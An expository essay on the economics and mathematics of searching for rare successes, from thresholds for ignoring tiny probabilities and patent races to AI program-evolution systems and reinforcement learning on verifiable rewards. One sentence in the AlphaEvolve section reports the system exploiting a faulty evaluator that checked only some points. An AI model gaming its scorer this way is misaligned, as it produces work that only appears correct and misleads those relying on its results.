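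The philosopher Bradley Monton defends this answer in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, arguing that people should treat very small probabilities as zero when making a decision, whatever is at stake. Smith defends a weaker view in *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?* and holds that people may ignore such probabilities but don't have to.

Proposed thresholds vary enormously, as Kosonen (2022) describes in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*. In the eighteenth century, the Comte de Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, the chance that a man of 56 would die on a given day, and the Marquis de Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768 for a similar reason. Monton suggests 1 in 2 quadrillion but thinks reasonable people can choose different thresholds. The St. Petersburg game is worth about $13 with Buffon's threshold and about $50 with Monton's.

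Any such threshold can rule out attempts that would probably succeed if repeated enough times. Suppose an attempt costs a cent and has a one-in-a-million chance of winning $1 million. Its expected value is $1, a hundred times its cost. Someone who follows Condorcet will treat the chance as zero and refuse. They will refuse even if they get the same offer three million times, when accepting would give them a 95 percent chance of the prize for at most $30,000. Monton's threshold would allow these attempts but rule out a Bitcoin guess, which has a one in 6 × 10^23 chance of success, and miners who ignored such chances would never add a block.

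Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, make the same kind of objection to the principle that people can ignore a risk if it is small enough. Suppose a chemical gives each person a one-in-a-million chance of dying, and a town of 1,000 people decides that this is too small to matter. If 5,000 such towns decide the same, there is a 99 percent chance that somebody will die. Looking at the whole population avoids this mistake, but Lundgren and Stefánsson think it makes the principle unusable, because a regulator would have to consider everyone the chemical might ever affect, along with all the other chemicals that people might introduce later.

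They also object that the principle can treat a worse option as equal to a better one. If two playground paints are identical except that one carries a tiny risk of cancer, anyone who ignores that risk completely has no reason to prefer the safer paint. Similarly, anyone who ignores a one-in-a-million chance of a prize has no reason to accept a free attempt at it.

Defenders can reply that the threshold should apply to a whole series of attempts. Kosonen considers this reply in a case where an asteroid is heading for Earth and many defence systems each have a tiny chance of stopping it. Together they would almost certainly succeed, so each operator should try. A drawback is that an operator's duty then depends on people far away. Under this reply, if there were only one system, its operator should ignore the same tiny chance and do nothing. This seems less troubling for a single searcher,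 who controls all the attempts and can say in advance how many there will be.

The threshold must then apply to the right description of the search. Pruss (2022), in *How to discount small probabilities*, imagines a game that pays a random whole number of dollars from −1 up to some very large number. Each possible payment has a probability below the threshold, but the game is obviously worth playing. *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* (2023) also starts from such lotteries. A search of three million attempts can be described in the same way. Success on any particular attempt has a chance of one in a million or less, although the chance of at least one success is 95 percent.

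Kosonen discusses grouping all outcomes of equal value, but this doesn't quite solve the problem for a search, because a later success uses more resources and is therefore worth slightly less. Another version ranks the outcomes from worst to best and ignores only the extreme ends, which keeps almost all of the 95 percent.

Even this version can lead people to pay for something they could have had free, according to Kosonen. A two-step search shows why. If each step has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, the whole search has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance, so someone with Condorcet's threshold will refuse to pay anything for it. But if the first step succeeds, the remaining chance is 1 in 1,000, and they may gladly pay to continue. They might therefore pay beforehand to prevent themselves from continuing later.

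Other defenders give a different account of which chances to ignore. In *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, Kaczmarek compares two cases. In the first, a man asks for pocket change and promises to use magic to save a quadrillion people in another dimension. In the second, a warlord will release medicine for millions of children if she gets the money and it snows in Los Angeles at dawn in seven days. Both chances are tiny, but Kaczmarek would pay only the warlord. Snow in Los Angeles is merely unlikely, while magic would overturn our best understanding of the world, and he thinks we may ignore possibilities that are outlandish in this way. By this standard, a search through a million chemical compounds is worth taking seriously, because a success would not be outlandish.

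Martin Smith (not the Smith who defended ignoring small probabilities) has also proposed a threshold based on how abnormal an outcome would be. Lundgren and Stefánsson reject his version too in *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?* (2023). Two other critics, Aven and Seif, reply that the principle is useful for handling risk in practice. Stefánsson and Lundgren answer them in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* (2022).

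Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* argues that our evidence often can't distinguish between very small probabilities, and that in such cases there may be good reason to round them down to zero. This applies to many searches, because after a few thousand failures a searcher can't tell a chance of one in a million from one in a trillion. But it gives no reason to ignore a chance that is both tiny and well known, such as the chance that a Bitcoin guess will succeed.

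### Almost hopeless searches for huge prizes

If people never ignore small chances, a large enough prize can justify almost any search. Kosonen illustrates the danger with a story in which Satan offers Pascal a coin flip. Heads will create an enormous number of happy planets, and tails will bring everyone on Earth fifty years of terrible pain. Satan will return every fifty years with the same offer until the coin lands heads, someone refuses, or the Sun makes life on Earth impossible.

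Pascal expects to win eventually, but the coin is so biased that even if humanity accepts all 20 million offers, the chance of getting even one head is one in a googolplex (a 1 followed by a googol of zeros, where a googol is 10^100). Satan makes up for this by offering a thousand googolplex happy planets. The average gain is then a thousand planets, and another attempt has a positive expected value at every stage, so Pascal keeps accepting and humanity almost certainly suffers for a billion years.

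A common argument for maximising expected value is that it works out best in the long run. Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, argues that nearly everyone who considers a long series of decisions would want to choose the highest expected value each time. This is persuasive when the series is likely to include many successes. A company that makes a billion attempts at one-in-a-million prizes can expect about 1,000 successes, with little variation. Pascal's series is far too short for his results to be likely to come near the average, and Kosonen points out that he is overwhelmingly likely to do better by refusing.

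One way to avoid Pascal's conclusion without ignoring any chance is to put an upper limit on how valuable an outcome can be. But near the limit, saving more lives adds almost no value. This has the awkward consequence that saving some very large number of people for certain would be better than an almost certain chance of saving any larger number.

Searches for ordinary prizes rarely raise this problem. Suppose a success were worth $100 trillion, somewhat less than the world produces in a year, and each attempt cost a cent. An attempt would be worth making only if its chance of success were above 1 in 10^16. In UNIFORM's search for a 1,000-token proof, each attempt's chance is thousands of orders of magnitude lower. A Bitcoin guess also has too low a chance to be worth a cent. Miners make such guesses only because each one costs them less than a billionth of a billionth of a dollar.

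## Searches by several parties

Bitcoin miners compete, but their guesses add up as though a single miner had made them all, because each miner's block contains different data and so no miner repeats another's guess. Most other searches are less efficient when several parties conduct them without coordinating, because they repeat some of one another's guesses. Suppose ten people want to open Maisy's three-digit safe, and each has time to try 100 codes. They are certain to open it if they divide the 1,000 codes among themselves, but if each picks 100 codes at random without telling the others, the chance that anyone opens it is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 percent.

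### Choosing between approaches

Searchers can also crowd onto the same approach because each thinks it is the best. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagined chemists who want to know the structure of an important molecule. Each chemist has a better chance with X-ray photographs than with guesswork and model-building, so they all use X-rays. But only that second method can reveal the structure, so the chemists never find it.

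Suppose 40 researchers must choose between two approaches to a problem, only one of which can work. Approach A has a 60 percent chance of being the right one, and B has a 40 percent chance. Each researcher on the right approach succeeds 5 percent of the time, independently of the others. If everyone chooses A, the chance of a discovery is

0.6 × (1 − 0.95^40) = 52 percent.

With 24 researchers on A and 16 on B, which is the best split, it is

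0.6 × (1 − 0.95^24) + 0.4 × (1 − 0.95^16) = 65 percent.

An extra researcher on A helps only if A is right and everyone else working on it fails. The first eight researchers should choose A, but a ninth would add slightly more by choosing B. A single searcher with 40 attempts would reach the same split by making eight attempts at A and then alternating between B and A.

Researchers who each want the best chance of making the discovery themselves will all choose A, because it gives them a 3 percent chance of success and B gives them 2 percent. Kitcher compared these high-minded scientists with "ruthless egoists" who want only the prize for the discovery. He assumed that if an approach works, everyone using it is equally likely to win. A researcher's chance of the prize is then the chance that their approach succeeds, divided by the number of people using it, so an approach becomes less attractive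 as more people join it.

In the example, the egoists settle with 30 on A and 10 on B, where nobody can improve their own chance of the prize by switching. The group then has a 63 percent chance of a discovery. If one researcher moved from A to B, the group's chance would rise by about half a percentage point, but the researcher's own chance of the prize would fall very slightly. Part of what a researcher gains by staying on A is credit that would otherwise go to a colleague.

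| Researchers | Everyone on A | Egoists | Best split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 38% | 39% (19 and 1) | 41% (14 and 6) |
| 40 | 52% | 63% (30 and 10) | 65% (24 and 16) |
| 100 | 60% | 92% (63 and 37) | 92% (54 and 46) |
| Unlimited | 60% | 100% | 100% |

If everyone uses A, the chance of a discovery never exceeds 60 percent, however many attempts they make. Copies of a model that all miss the same things face the same kind of limit. The egoists avoid this limit without anyone directing them.

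Researchers can still get stuck on one approach if another needs a minimum number of people. Suppose B can't work with fewer than five researchers, and all 40 are on A. Anyone who switches alone has no chance of the prize, so nobody switches. Kitcher's remedy is a laboratory director who can move a whole group to B. If five researchers move together, each one's chance of the prize rises from 1.3 to 1.8 percent.

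Stubbornness can also keep an unpopular approach alive. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force could move the continents, but the geologist Alexander du Toit kept developing Alfred Wegener's theory that they drift. Kitcher thinks this helped geology, whether or not du Toit's choice was rational. In *Timing Technology*, Gwern makes a similar case for overoptimistic company founders. Their ventures are often bad bets for them but let society explore ideas that a cautious investor would skip.

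### Rewarding only the first success

Scientists usually give all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first, even if a rival was days behind. The philosopher Michael Strevens defends this priority rule in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003) as a way of distributing researchers among projects. Society usually gains little by paying for a second proof of the same theorem.

If every success earned the same reward, however many people had succeeded before, a researcher's prospects would not depend on how crowded an approach was. All 40 researchers would choose A, and the chance of a discovery would be 52 percent. Rewarding only the first success raises that chance to 63 percent.

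This assumes that people can recognise a real success. Kitcher stipulates that they can tell whether any answer is right or wrong, but Amgen failed to reproduce most of the prominent cancer findings it tested. Felipe Romero argues in *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) that the priority rule discourages scientists from repeating one another's work, because those who come second get little or no credit. A field that follows the rule may therefore divide its researchers well among new projects but leave too few to check the results. In *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery* (2020), Rubin and Schneider question whether the rule rewards people fairly, given how news of a discovery spreads through a community.

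### Waiting for others to pay

Kitcher's egoists all want to search, because only a searcher can win the prize. When everyone can use a discovery, it may be better to let somebody else search for it. In *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, Keller, Rady and Cripps (2005) modelled this problem by giving each player a slot machine, or "bandit", with two arms. The safe arm pays a known income. The risky arms are either all good, and pay out at random times, or all bad, and never pay. Players see one another's choices and results.

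One of their examples is a group of oil companies deciding whether to explore a new site. Each company can earn $1 million a year from its old field. If the new site is good, a company working there full time makes a $20 million find about once every ten years, or $2 million a year on average. The companies initially think there is a 50 percent chance that the site is good, and they discount future income at 10 percent a year. The first find proves that the site is good, so all the companies move there.

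Until then, silence makes them more pessimistic. If p is the probability that the site is good, K is the number of companies searching, and λ is the rate of finds per company at a good site (0.1 a year here), then p changes at the rate

dp/dt = −Kλp(1 − p).

N companies that wanted to maximise their joint income would all search until p fell to

p* = μs / ((μ + N)(g − s) + μs),

where s is the income from the old field, g is the average income from a good new site, and μ is the discount rate divided by λ. With these numbers, p* is 1/(N + 2). A lone company would stop at 33 percent, by the same kind of rule that tells any single searcher when to give up, and eight companies acting together would stop at 10 percent. The group should search longer because a find would benefit all eight companies.

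Companies acting separately do much worse. Keller and colleagues proved that if each company's choice depends only on the current belief, there is exactly one equilibrium in which all the companies behave alike. In that equilibrium, the search goes no further than it would with a single company, however many companies there are.

| Companies | Joint search stops at | Company-years of joint search | Good sites missed by joint search | Good sites missed in the equilibrium |
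|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 6.9 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 |
| 2 | 25% | 11 | 1 in 3 | 1 in 2 |
| 8 | 10% | 22 | 1 in 9 | 1 in 2 |
| 98 | 1% | 46 | 1 in 99 | 1 in 2 |

The search is also slow. Eight companies would begin to hold back within three weeks, when their belief had slipped from 50 to 49 percent, because each would rather another company did the searching. At 40 percent, a lone company would still search full time, but the eight together would do only about 16 percent of one company's work. Their effort would shrink towards zero as the belief approached 33 percent, so the total would never exceed 6.9 company-years, even with unlimited time.

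Each company stops searching too early because it pays the whole cost of its own search but receives only part of the benefit. Eight companies should jointly stop when the benefit to the group of a little more searching by one of them just covers the cost. The company that does the searching gets only an eighth of that benefit, so it would have quit long before.

If two companies take a limited number of turns searching, they do the same total amount of searching as in the symmetric equilibrium, but faster, and sharing the burden more equally makes it faster still. The total doesn't increase because whichever company has the last turn will stop where it would have stopped alone. With an endless series of ever-shorter turns, nobody has a last turn, and the total can come close to the total under joint search. Even then, the search is slower than it should be, because the companies search one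 at a time when all of them should be searching at once. Keller and colleagues proved that every equilibrium of this kind falls short of joint search in some way.

Patrick Bolton and Christopher Harris showed in 1999 that a company may search for longer than it would alone to encourage others to join in. *Strategic experimentation with Poisson bandits* (2010) explains that this happens only if the first company's work makes others more likely to search later, and their searching is useful to the first company. If the first find proves that the site is good, the first company has nothing left to learn from the others, so it has no reason to encourage them. If the find is promising but not conclusive, the others' results are still useful, and each company has more reason to go first.

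### Racing for a patent

A patent reverses the incentive to wait, because only the first to succeed can use the discovery. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, modelled companies that each make one investment in research. Each company succeeds at a random date, which is earlier on average if it invests more, and the first to succeed wins the whole prize. With more rivals, each company invests less, but the first success comes sooner on average.

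Loury found two kinds of waste, even when the prize equals the invention's full value to society. Each company invests too much because it ignores that its success would make its rivals' research worthless. Too many companies also enter, since a newcomer counts any prize it might take from the others as a gain.

The second kind is easy to calculate if every laboratory is the same size. Suppose a drug is worth $100 million when discovered, a laboratory costs $10 million to set up, and each laboratory takes ten years on average to find the drug. With a discount rate of 10 percent a year, the discovery expected from n laboratories is worth 100n/(n + 1) million dollars today, and each laboratory's expected share of that is equal.

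| Laboratories | Average wait | Value of the discovery today | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years | $50 million | $10 million | $40 million |
| 2 | 5 years | $67 million | $20 million | $47 million |
| 5 | 2 years | $83 million | $50 million | $33 million |
| 9 | 13 months | $90 million | $90 million | Nothing |

A single owner would set up two laboratories, but rivals will keep entering as long as they expect to cover their costs, which can bring the number to nine. The ninth laboratory expects to earn $10 million but increases the value of the discovery by only $1.1 million. The other $8.9 million comes out of the other eight laboratories' expected earnings. Together, the nine find the drug almost four years sooner than the single owner would, but their costs use up its entire value.

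In Loury's model, past research doesn't affect a company's current chance of success, so nobody can get ahead. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* considers what happens when experience does help. A company that has fallen behind drops out, even if its chance of winning is almost as good as the leader's, unless it has some way to jump ahead. Its exit saves money on duplicated research but may leave only one company working on the problem.

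Whether rivals search too little or too much therefore depends largely on who benefits from a success. The oil companies wait because one company's find helps them all, while the drug laboratories rush because the winner gains at the others' expense. Neither group is likely to make the same number of attempts as a single owner with the same resources.

### Discoveries made more than once

Rivals often reach the same result at about the same time. Edison and the British inventor Joseph Swan both patented electric lamps in 1879. The Psychologist uses this example to explain why sociologists might regard an invention as inevitable. They could argue that someone else would have made the lamp if neither man had been born. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of such cases under the title "Are Inventions Inevitable?"

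Robert Merton, another sociologist, made the claim more precise by arguing that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge has accumulated and enough investigators are paying attention to the problem (quoted in Simonton, *Creativity in Science*, 2004). This is a version of the argument from repetition with a finite number of attempts, since knowledge makes each attempt more likely to succeed and attention increases the number of attempts.

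The historian of science Derek de Solla Price suggested a different way to explain the same cases. Imagine 1,000 apples on a tree and 1,000 blindfolded men who each reach for one at random. Some apples will attract two or three hands, although nothing made those apples special. The number of hands per apple follows a Poisson distribution, which describes how often an event happens when it has many small, independent chances to happen. With an average of m finders per discovery, the share with exactly k finders is

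e^(−m) × m^k / k!

| Finders | Average of one | Average of five |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.7% |
| One | 37% | 3% |
| Two | 18% | 8% |
| Three | 6% | 14% |
| Four or more | 2% | 73% |

If discoveries were inevitable because each had many likely finders, the counts should resemble the right-hand column, with hardly any discoveries missed and large groups of finders more common than pairs. If luck dominates and possible discoveries have about one finder on average, pairs should be three times as common as triples, and more than a third of possible discoveries should never be made. If discoveries depend on rare geniuses, few should have more than one finder, since nobody else could have done the work.

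In *Abstracts 1-199*, Simonton summarises two of his own tests. In 1978 he found that a Poisson distribution accounted for almost all the variation in the counts collected by Merton and by Ogburn and Thomas. He concluded that discoveries were so improbable that a large proportion would never be made, and that neither social inevitability nor great genius could be the whole explanation because luck mattered too much. In 1979 he studied 579 multiple discoveries and 789 scientists and inventors. The results most strongly supported chance as an explanation, followed by the spirit of the times.

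The fit shows that multiple discoveries don't prove inevitability, because luck can produce them too. It is weaker evidence for the claim that many discoveries are never made. Nobody can list the discoveries that were never made, so their number is estimated by extending the curve to zero finders, where there can be no data.

The Poisson model also leaves out publication, which can keep a practically inevitable discovery from becoming a multiple. Suppose people would find a certain result once every five years on average, and news of it takes a year to reach everyone who is looking. After the first discovery, the chance that anyone else will make it independently before hearing the news is only 18 percent. Most such results will therefore have a single discoverer, even though the chance that one would remain unfound for 50 years is about 1 in 22,000.

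Modern records give a better idea of how common multiples are. Biologists who work out a protein's structure usually submit it to a public database before they publish, and the database keeps it confidential until then. This lets researchers count teams independently working on the same protein. Clancy reports in *How common is independent discovery?* that Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein found multiple discovery in 2.9 percent of proteins, close to the rate in a 1974 study by Warren Hagstrom. Under the simple Poisson model, that rate would mean an average of 0.06 finders per protein, with 94 percent of structures going unfound. But a structure nobody finds this year may be found next year, so the low rate is weak evidence about whether it will be found eventually.

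Even these records miss some duplicated work, because a team that gives up when it hears of a rival's success may never submit anything. Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin note in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* (1987) that multiple discoveries understate how much research effort is duplicated.

Simultaneous discoveries are also a selected sample, since they come from problems that several people had chosen to work on. They can't show how long an idea might go untried. Gwern traces virtual reality back to the 1950s and describes the many companies that failed to make it work. Palmer Luckey, whose company Oculus finally built a popular headset, said that someone could have built it in 2007 for a few thousand dollars, but nobody was paying attention.

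## What rare breakthroughs do for the rest of a search

Once Oculus had sold a working headset, other companies didn't have to find out whether one was possible. Most research continues after a success, unlike a search that needs only one, and later attempts can start from that success. A rare success may then be worth more than everything before it.

### The best of many attempts

If a company designs 1,000 batteries and manufactures only the best one, all its revenue comes from that design. In a search like this, the value of more attempts depends on how quickly they improve the best result.

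Suppose each attempt's score is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. After N attempts, the next one is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so its chance of setting a record is 1/(N + 1). A search averages 7.5 records in 1,000 attempts and 14.4 in a million, whatever the distribution, but the size of each improvement depends on the distribution's upper tail.

Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, proves a theorem that links the two. If Z is the best of N draws, then N times the chance that a new draw exceeds Z settles, as N grows, into a random number with a mean of one. To find a typical best score z, we can therefore solve N × P(draw > z) = 1:

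- **Normal distribution (bell curve).** The chance of exceeding z falls roughly as e^(−z²/2), so z ≈ √(2 ln N).
- **Exponential distribution with mean 1.** The chance is e^(−z), so z = ln N.
- **Pareto distribution with exponent a and a minimum of 1.** The chance is z^(−a), so z = N^(1/a).

| Draws | Normal | Exponential | Pareto, a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.7 | 6.9 | 32 |
| 1 million | 5.3 | 13.8 | 1,000 |
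| 1 billion | 6.4 | 20.7 | 31,600 |

The formula for the normal distribution overestimates the best score by roughly 10 percent. Increasing the number of draws from 1,000 to a million doubles the best exponential score but multiplies the best Pareto score by 32, because the Pareto distribution has a heavy tail.

A heavy tail also justifies a much longer search. Suppose each draw reduces the searcher's net gain by 0.001 in the table's units. By Weitzman's rule, the searcher should stop once another draw would raise the best score by less than 0.001 on average. For the exponential distribution, that threshold is a score of 6.9. Reaching it takes 1,000 draws on average and leaves an average net gain of 6.9. For the Pareto distribution, the threshold is 1,000, which takes a million draws on average to reach and leaves an average net gain of 1,000.

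Actual returns are very uneven. In 2000 the economists F. M. Scherer and Dietmar Harhoff examined eight data sets on inventions and innovations from companies and universities. In each set, the top tenth earned between 48 and 93 percent of the total. If the returns followed a Pareto distribution throughout, its exponent a would lie between about 1.03 and 1.5.

Other distributions can be just as uneven, however, such as the lognormal, in which the logarithm of the value follows a bell curve. We can choose a lognormal and a Pareto so that the top tenth of values makes up 76 percent of the total in both. Going from 1,000 draws to a million then multiplies the best result by about 26 in the lognormal case and by more than 400 in the Pareto case. Data like Scherer and Harhoff's are good evidence that a few successes pay for most of the failures, but a searcher can't use them to work out how much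 a thousand times more attempts would bring.

### Growth by combining ideas

The same formulas apply to economic growth. In 1997 the economist Samuel Kortum modelled an economy that tries more ideas every year and uses the best one. Steady percentage growth in the number of ideas tried produces steady percentage growth in productivity only if the values of ideas have a Pareto tail. With an exponential tail, the best idea improves by a fixed amount each year, so percentage growth falls toward zero.

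Jones gets steady growth without a heavy tail by treating ideas as recipes that combine existing ingredients. Each ingredient is either in a recipe or not, so n ingredients allow 2^n possible recipes. With an exponential tail, the value of the best recipe grows with the logarithm of the number of recipes, which is proportional to n. Doubling the number of ingredients therefore doubles that value, from about 6.9 for 10 ingredients to 13.9 for 20 and 27.7 for 40.

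The two models predict different numbers of records per year. In Kortum's, each record multiplies the old best by a similar factor, so a constant number a year is enough. In Jones's, each record adds only a small amount, so the number per year has to keep rising. Jones finds that the yearly numbers of patents, breakthrough patents and academic publications have risen substantially, which favours his model. The evidence is indirect, since a patent needn't beat the best existing technology, and companies may patent more for legal reasons.

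The bigger difficulty is the time and effort needed to try so many recipes. Forty ingredients allow about a trillion recipes, and Jones repeats a remark by the economist George Akerlof that most combinations are like chicken ice cream. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery*, object that Jones's result depends on evaluating every combination. A searcher who can test only a thousand recipes gets the best of a thousand draws, however many recipes exist.

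### Making a discovery once

A discovery made once can be used any number of times. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that AlphaEvolve, its system for improving programs, found a better rule for assigning work to the machines in Google's data centres. The rule had been in use for more than a year and was recovering an average of 0.7 percent of the company's computing resources worldwide. In a fleet of a million machines, that would equal 7,000 extra machines for as long as the rule stayed in use. Google Cloud also credits AlphaEvolve with speeding up an important part of the code for the Gemini models by 23 percent, which cut their training time by 1 percent.

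Copying a discovery can make an otherwise unprofitable search worthwhile. Suppose an attempt costs $100 and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding an improvement worth $10 per machine. The attempt is worth a cent on average to someone with one machine and $10,000 to someone with a million.

A copy helps only with the same problem, though. To make progress on a different problem, or on a later stage of the same one, the searcher needs to reuse part of what worked.

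### Keeping partial successes

Suppose a solution has ten steps, and each attempt at a step has a 1/10 chance of being right. A searcher who has to get all ten right in a single attempt needs 10^10 attempts on average, while one who can check each step and keep the correct ones needs about 10 attempts per step, or 100 in all. In general, s steps that each have a chance q of being right take 1/q^s attempts on average if they must all be right at once, but s/q if the searcher can keep each success.

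Even occasional checks save a great deal of work. In this table, each attempt tries all the steps up to the next check:

| Steps between checks | Stages | Average attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | 5 | 500 |
| 5 | 2 | 200,000 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 billion |

Biologists call this cumulative selection when it happens in evolution. If somebody locked each correct letter of "banana" in place before the typing monkey went on to the next, the monkey would need an average of 300 key presses on the 50-key keyboard instead of billions. But that person would have to know the word already. The biologist Richard Dawkins made a similar demonstration famous in 1986 with a line from *Hamlet*, and conceded that it was misleading because evolution has no distant target.

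Many problems give no sign of partial progress. If Maisy's ten-digit safe clicked at every correct digit, she could open it in at most 100 tries. Without the clicks, a code with nine correct digits looks the same as one with none. Designers of encryption likewise try to prevent an attacker from telling a nearly correct key from a completely wrong one.

Partial progress can also be misleading. If the best design needs two changes that each make things worse alone, a searcher who keeps only improvements will never reach it by making one change at a time.

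Mistaken checks also do harm, because errors build up. In the ten-step example, suppose the check on each step accepts every correct result and 10 percent of wrong ones. Only 53 percent of the accepted steps will be correct, and the chance that all ten are correct is 0.16 percent. If a reliable final test reveals the failure, the searcher can start again. Succeeding takes, on average, about 610 rounds of 53 attempts, or roughly 32,000 attempts. This is far more than the 100 needed with perfect checks, but a search without partial checks would take about 300,000 times as many.

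### Evolving programs

FunSearch, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, applied cumulative selection to computer programs. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, a 2026 paper, describes it as one of the first language-model systems to get results on open mathematical problems. FunSearch improved the known bounds for cap sets (collections of points with no three in a line) and found better rules for packing items into bins.

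AlphaEvolve followed in 2025. The user supplies a simple starting program and an evaluator that runs and scores programs. A language model rewrites some of the better programs, the evaluator scores the new versions, and the best become starting points for the next round. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) compares AlphaEvolve with FunSearch, which evolved a single function of up to 20 lines and used millions of samples from a small model. AlphaEvolve can evolve hundreds of lines, benefits from stronger models and needs only thousands of samples.

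Georgiev and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known results in most cases and improved on several. They usually had it evolve programs that search for a solution instead of programs that output one directly. Each program started from the best solution so far and had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve it. One slow call to the language model could therefore produce a fast search through millions of candidates.

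On one fairly easy problem, the cheapest way to beat the published result was to call a weak model many times, which cost a few dollars. The weak model needed about twice as many calls as a strong one, but its price per token was 15 to 30 times lower. On a harder problem, the weak model never found the most elaborate solutions.

The method depends on a score that rewards partial progress. Georgiev and colleagues used it to look for an arrangement of cylinders that all touch one another. A score based on the distances between cylinders worked better than a count of the touching cylinders, because it also rewarded near misses. Sometimes the system exploited a faulty score. For example, an evaluator that checked only some points to see whether a function was positive could accept one that was negative in between.

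It is less clear how much of the success comes from selection. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared ShinkaEvolve, an open system similar to AlphaEvolve, with two much simpler methods. One asked a model for many independent programs and kept the best. The other showed the model randomly chosen earlier programs that had run without errors, whatever their scores. Each method had a $20 budget for each of nine mathematical problems. Independent attempts matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, and the method that reused earlier programs did so on six.

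The researchers ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, so luck may have affected individual comparisons. The prompt and the way a problem was stated clearly mattered. With expert advice in the prompt, ShinkaEvolve reached the best known result for packing 26 circles into a square in all three runs, compared with one of three with a plain prompt. For another problem, the search methods had all lowered a bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When the researchers restated the problem so that the programs could search a wider class of functions, every method reached 0.3482.

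Building on earlier results probably matters more when a solution needs many stages. One of the nine problems asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one in 11 dimensions. AlphaEvolve had found 593, while ShinkaEvolve found 402 and the two simple methods each found 438. But AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert advice, so we can't use this gap to measure the value of selection alone.

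Later runs have often been small. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) covers 121 runs of four such systems, which together proposed 10,672 different programs. A typical run of 100 rounds made about 134 calls to a language model and used roughly 2.2 million tokens. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) replaces the single request for a rewrite with an agent that can run up to ten analyses before submitting a program.

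Newer systems also use proof checkers to decide what to keep. AlphaProof Nexus, another Google DeepMind system, uses evolutionary methods to search for proofs in Lean. According to Perlavisión's *De Google DeepMind, llega una IA para las matemáticas*, it solved 9 of 353 open problems posed by Erdős and 44 of 492 open conjectures about number sequences, though critics say several solutions were already in the literature.

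*Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush, November 2026) announced a search by teams of AI agents for ways to run calculations on quantum computers with fewer resources. Agents could add an idea to a shared notebook only after it passed a check by the proof checker Lean, so each team could build on the others' successes without inheriting their logical mistakes. Every four hours, agents from the different teams met to compare proposals. Infobae's *Google usó agentes de IA para abaratar hasta 11,8 veces un cálculo* (2026) reports that the resources needed kept falling until the experiment ended, by a factor of 11.8 for one calculation used in fusion research.

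### A memory that grows

Gwern's *LLM Daydreaming* proposes a search through random pairs of ideas that would use cumulative selection. One language model would look for a connection between the two ideas, and a second would score the result for novelty, coherence and usefulness. The program would add good results to its store of concepts, where it could combine them with the others.

A store of 10,000 concepts contains about 50 million pairs and 167 billion groups of three. Suppose one valuable idea combines three particular concepts. Finding it by trying groups of three at random would take about 167 billion attempts on average. If exactly one pair within the group is interesting enough to keep, the program can find that pair first and then combine it with the third concept, for a total of about 100 million attempts. If none of the pairs is interesting alone, the loop has nothing to keep.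 Gwern suspects that such ideas may be too rare to be worth pursuing.

Every result the program keeps also adds about 10,000 new pairs, so the search doesn't run out of pairs to try. But a bad idea adds just as many pairs as a good one. In mathematics, a proof checker can keep bad ideas out, but Gwern's critic is another language model, and language models often accept wrong answers when used as judges. Gwern raises this risk and asks whether more reliable reviewers should check ideas before the program saves them.

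Gwern guesses that this background thinking might cost up to 20 times as much as the useful work. Few users would pay that for an occasional insight, so he suggests that AI companies could pay for the search once and train smaller, cheaper models on the results.

### Training on rare successes

AI companies already train models on the models' own successes. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts each training problem several times, a program grades the attempts, and training makes the successful answers more likely. A model could therefore learn to routinely produce a solution it first found once in 10,000 attempts. Anyone can copy a known solution, so this training is valuable mainly if the model also improves on similar problems.

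Problems that the model never solves are harder to learn from. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain why, using a common method called GRPO. It gives each attempt a weight of

(reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards,

with a small constant in the denominator to avoid division by zero. The reward is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. If one of eight attempts succeeds, its weight is about +2.6 and each failure gets about −0.4, so training makes the successful answer more likely. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average and every weight is zero. The attempts then give the model no direction in which to change.

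If the chance per attempt is 1 in 1,000, a group of eight attempts contains a success only 0.8 percent of the time. The model would need about 125 such groups, on average, to learn anything from the problem.

*Don't Let Gains FADE* (Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation of the rewards. In that version, a problem's average influence on training is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the model's success rate on the problem. This influence is largest at p = 1/2 and about 250 times smaller at p = 1/1,000. Giving hard problems more influence makes each training step more informative but also noisier, because the step depends on fewer successes.

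### Whether training adds new successes

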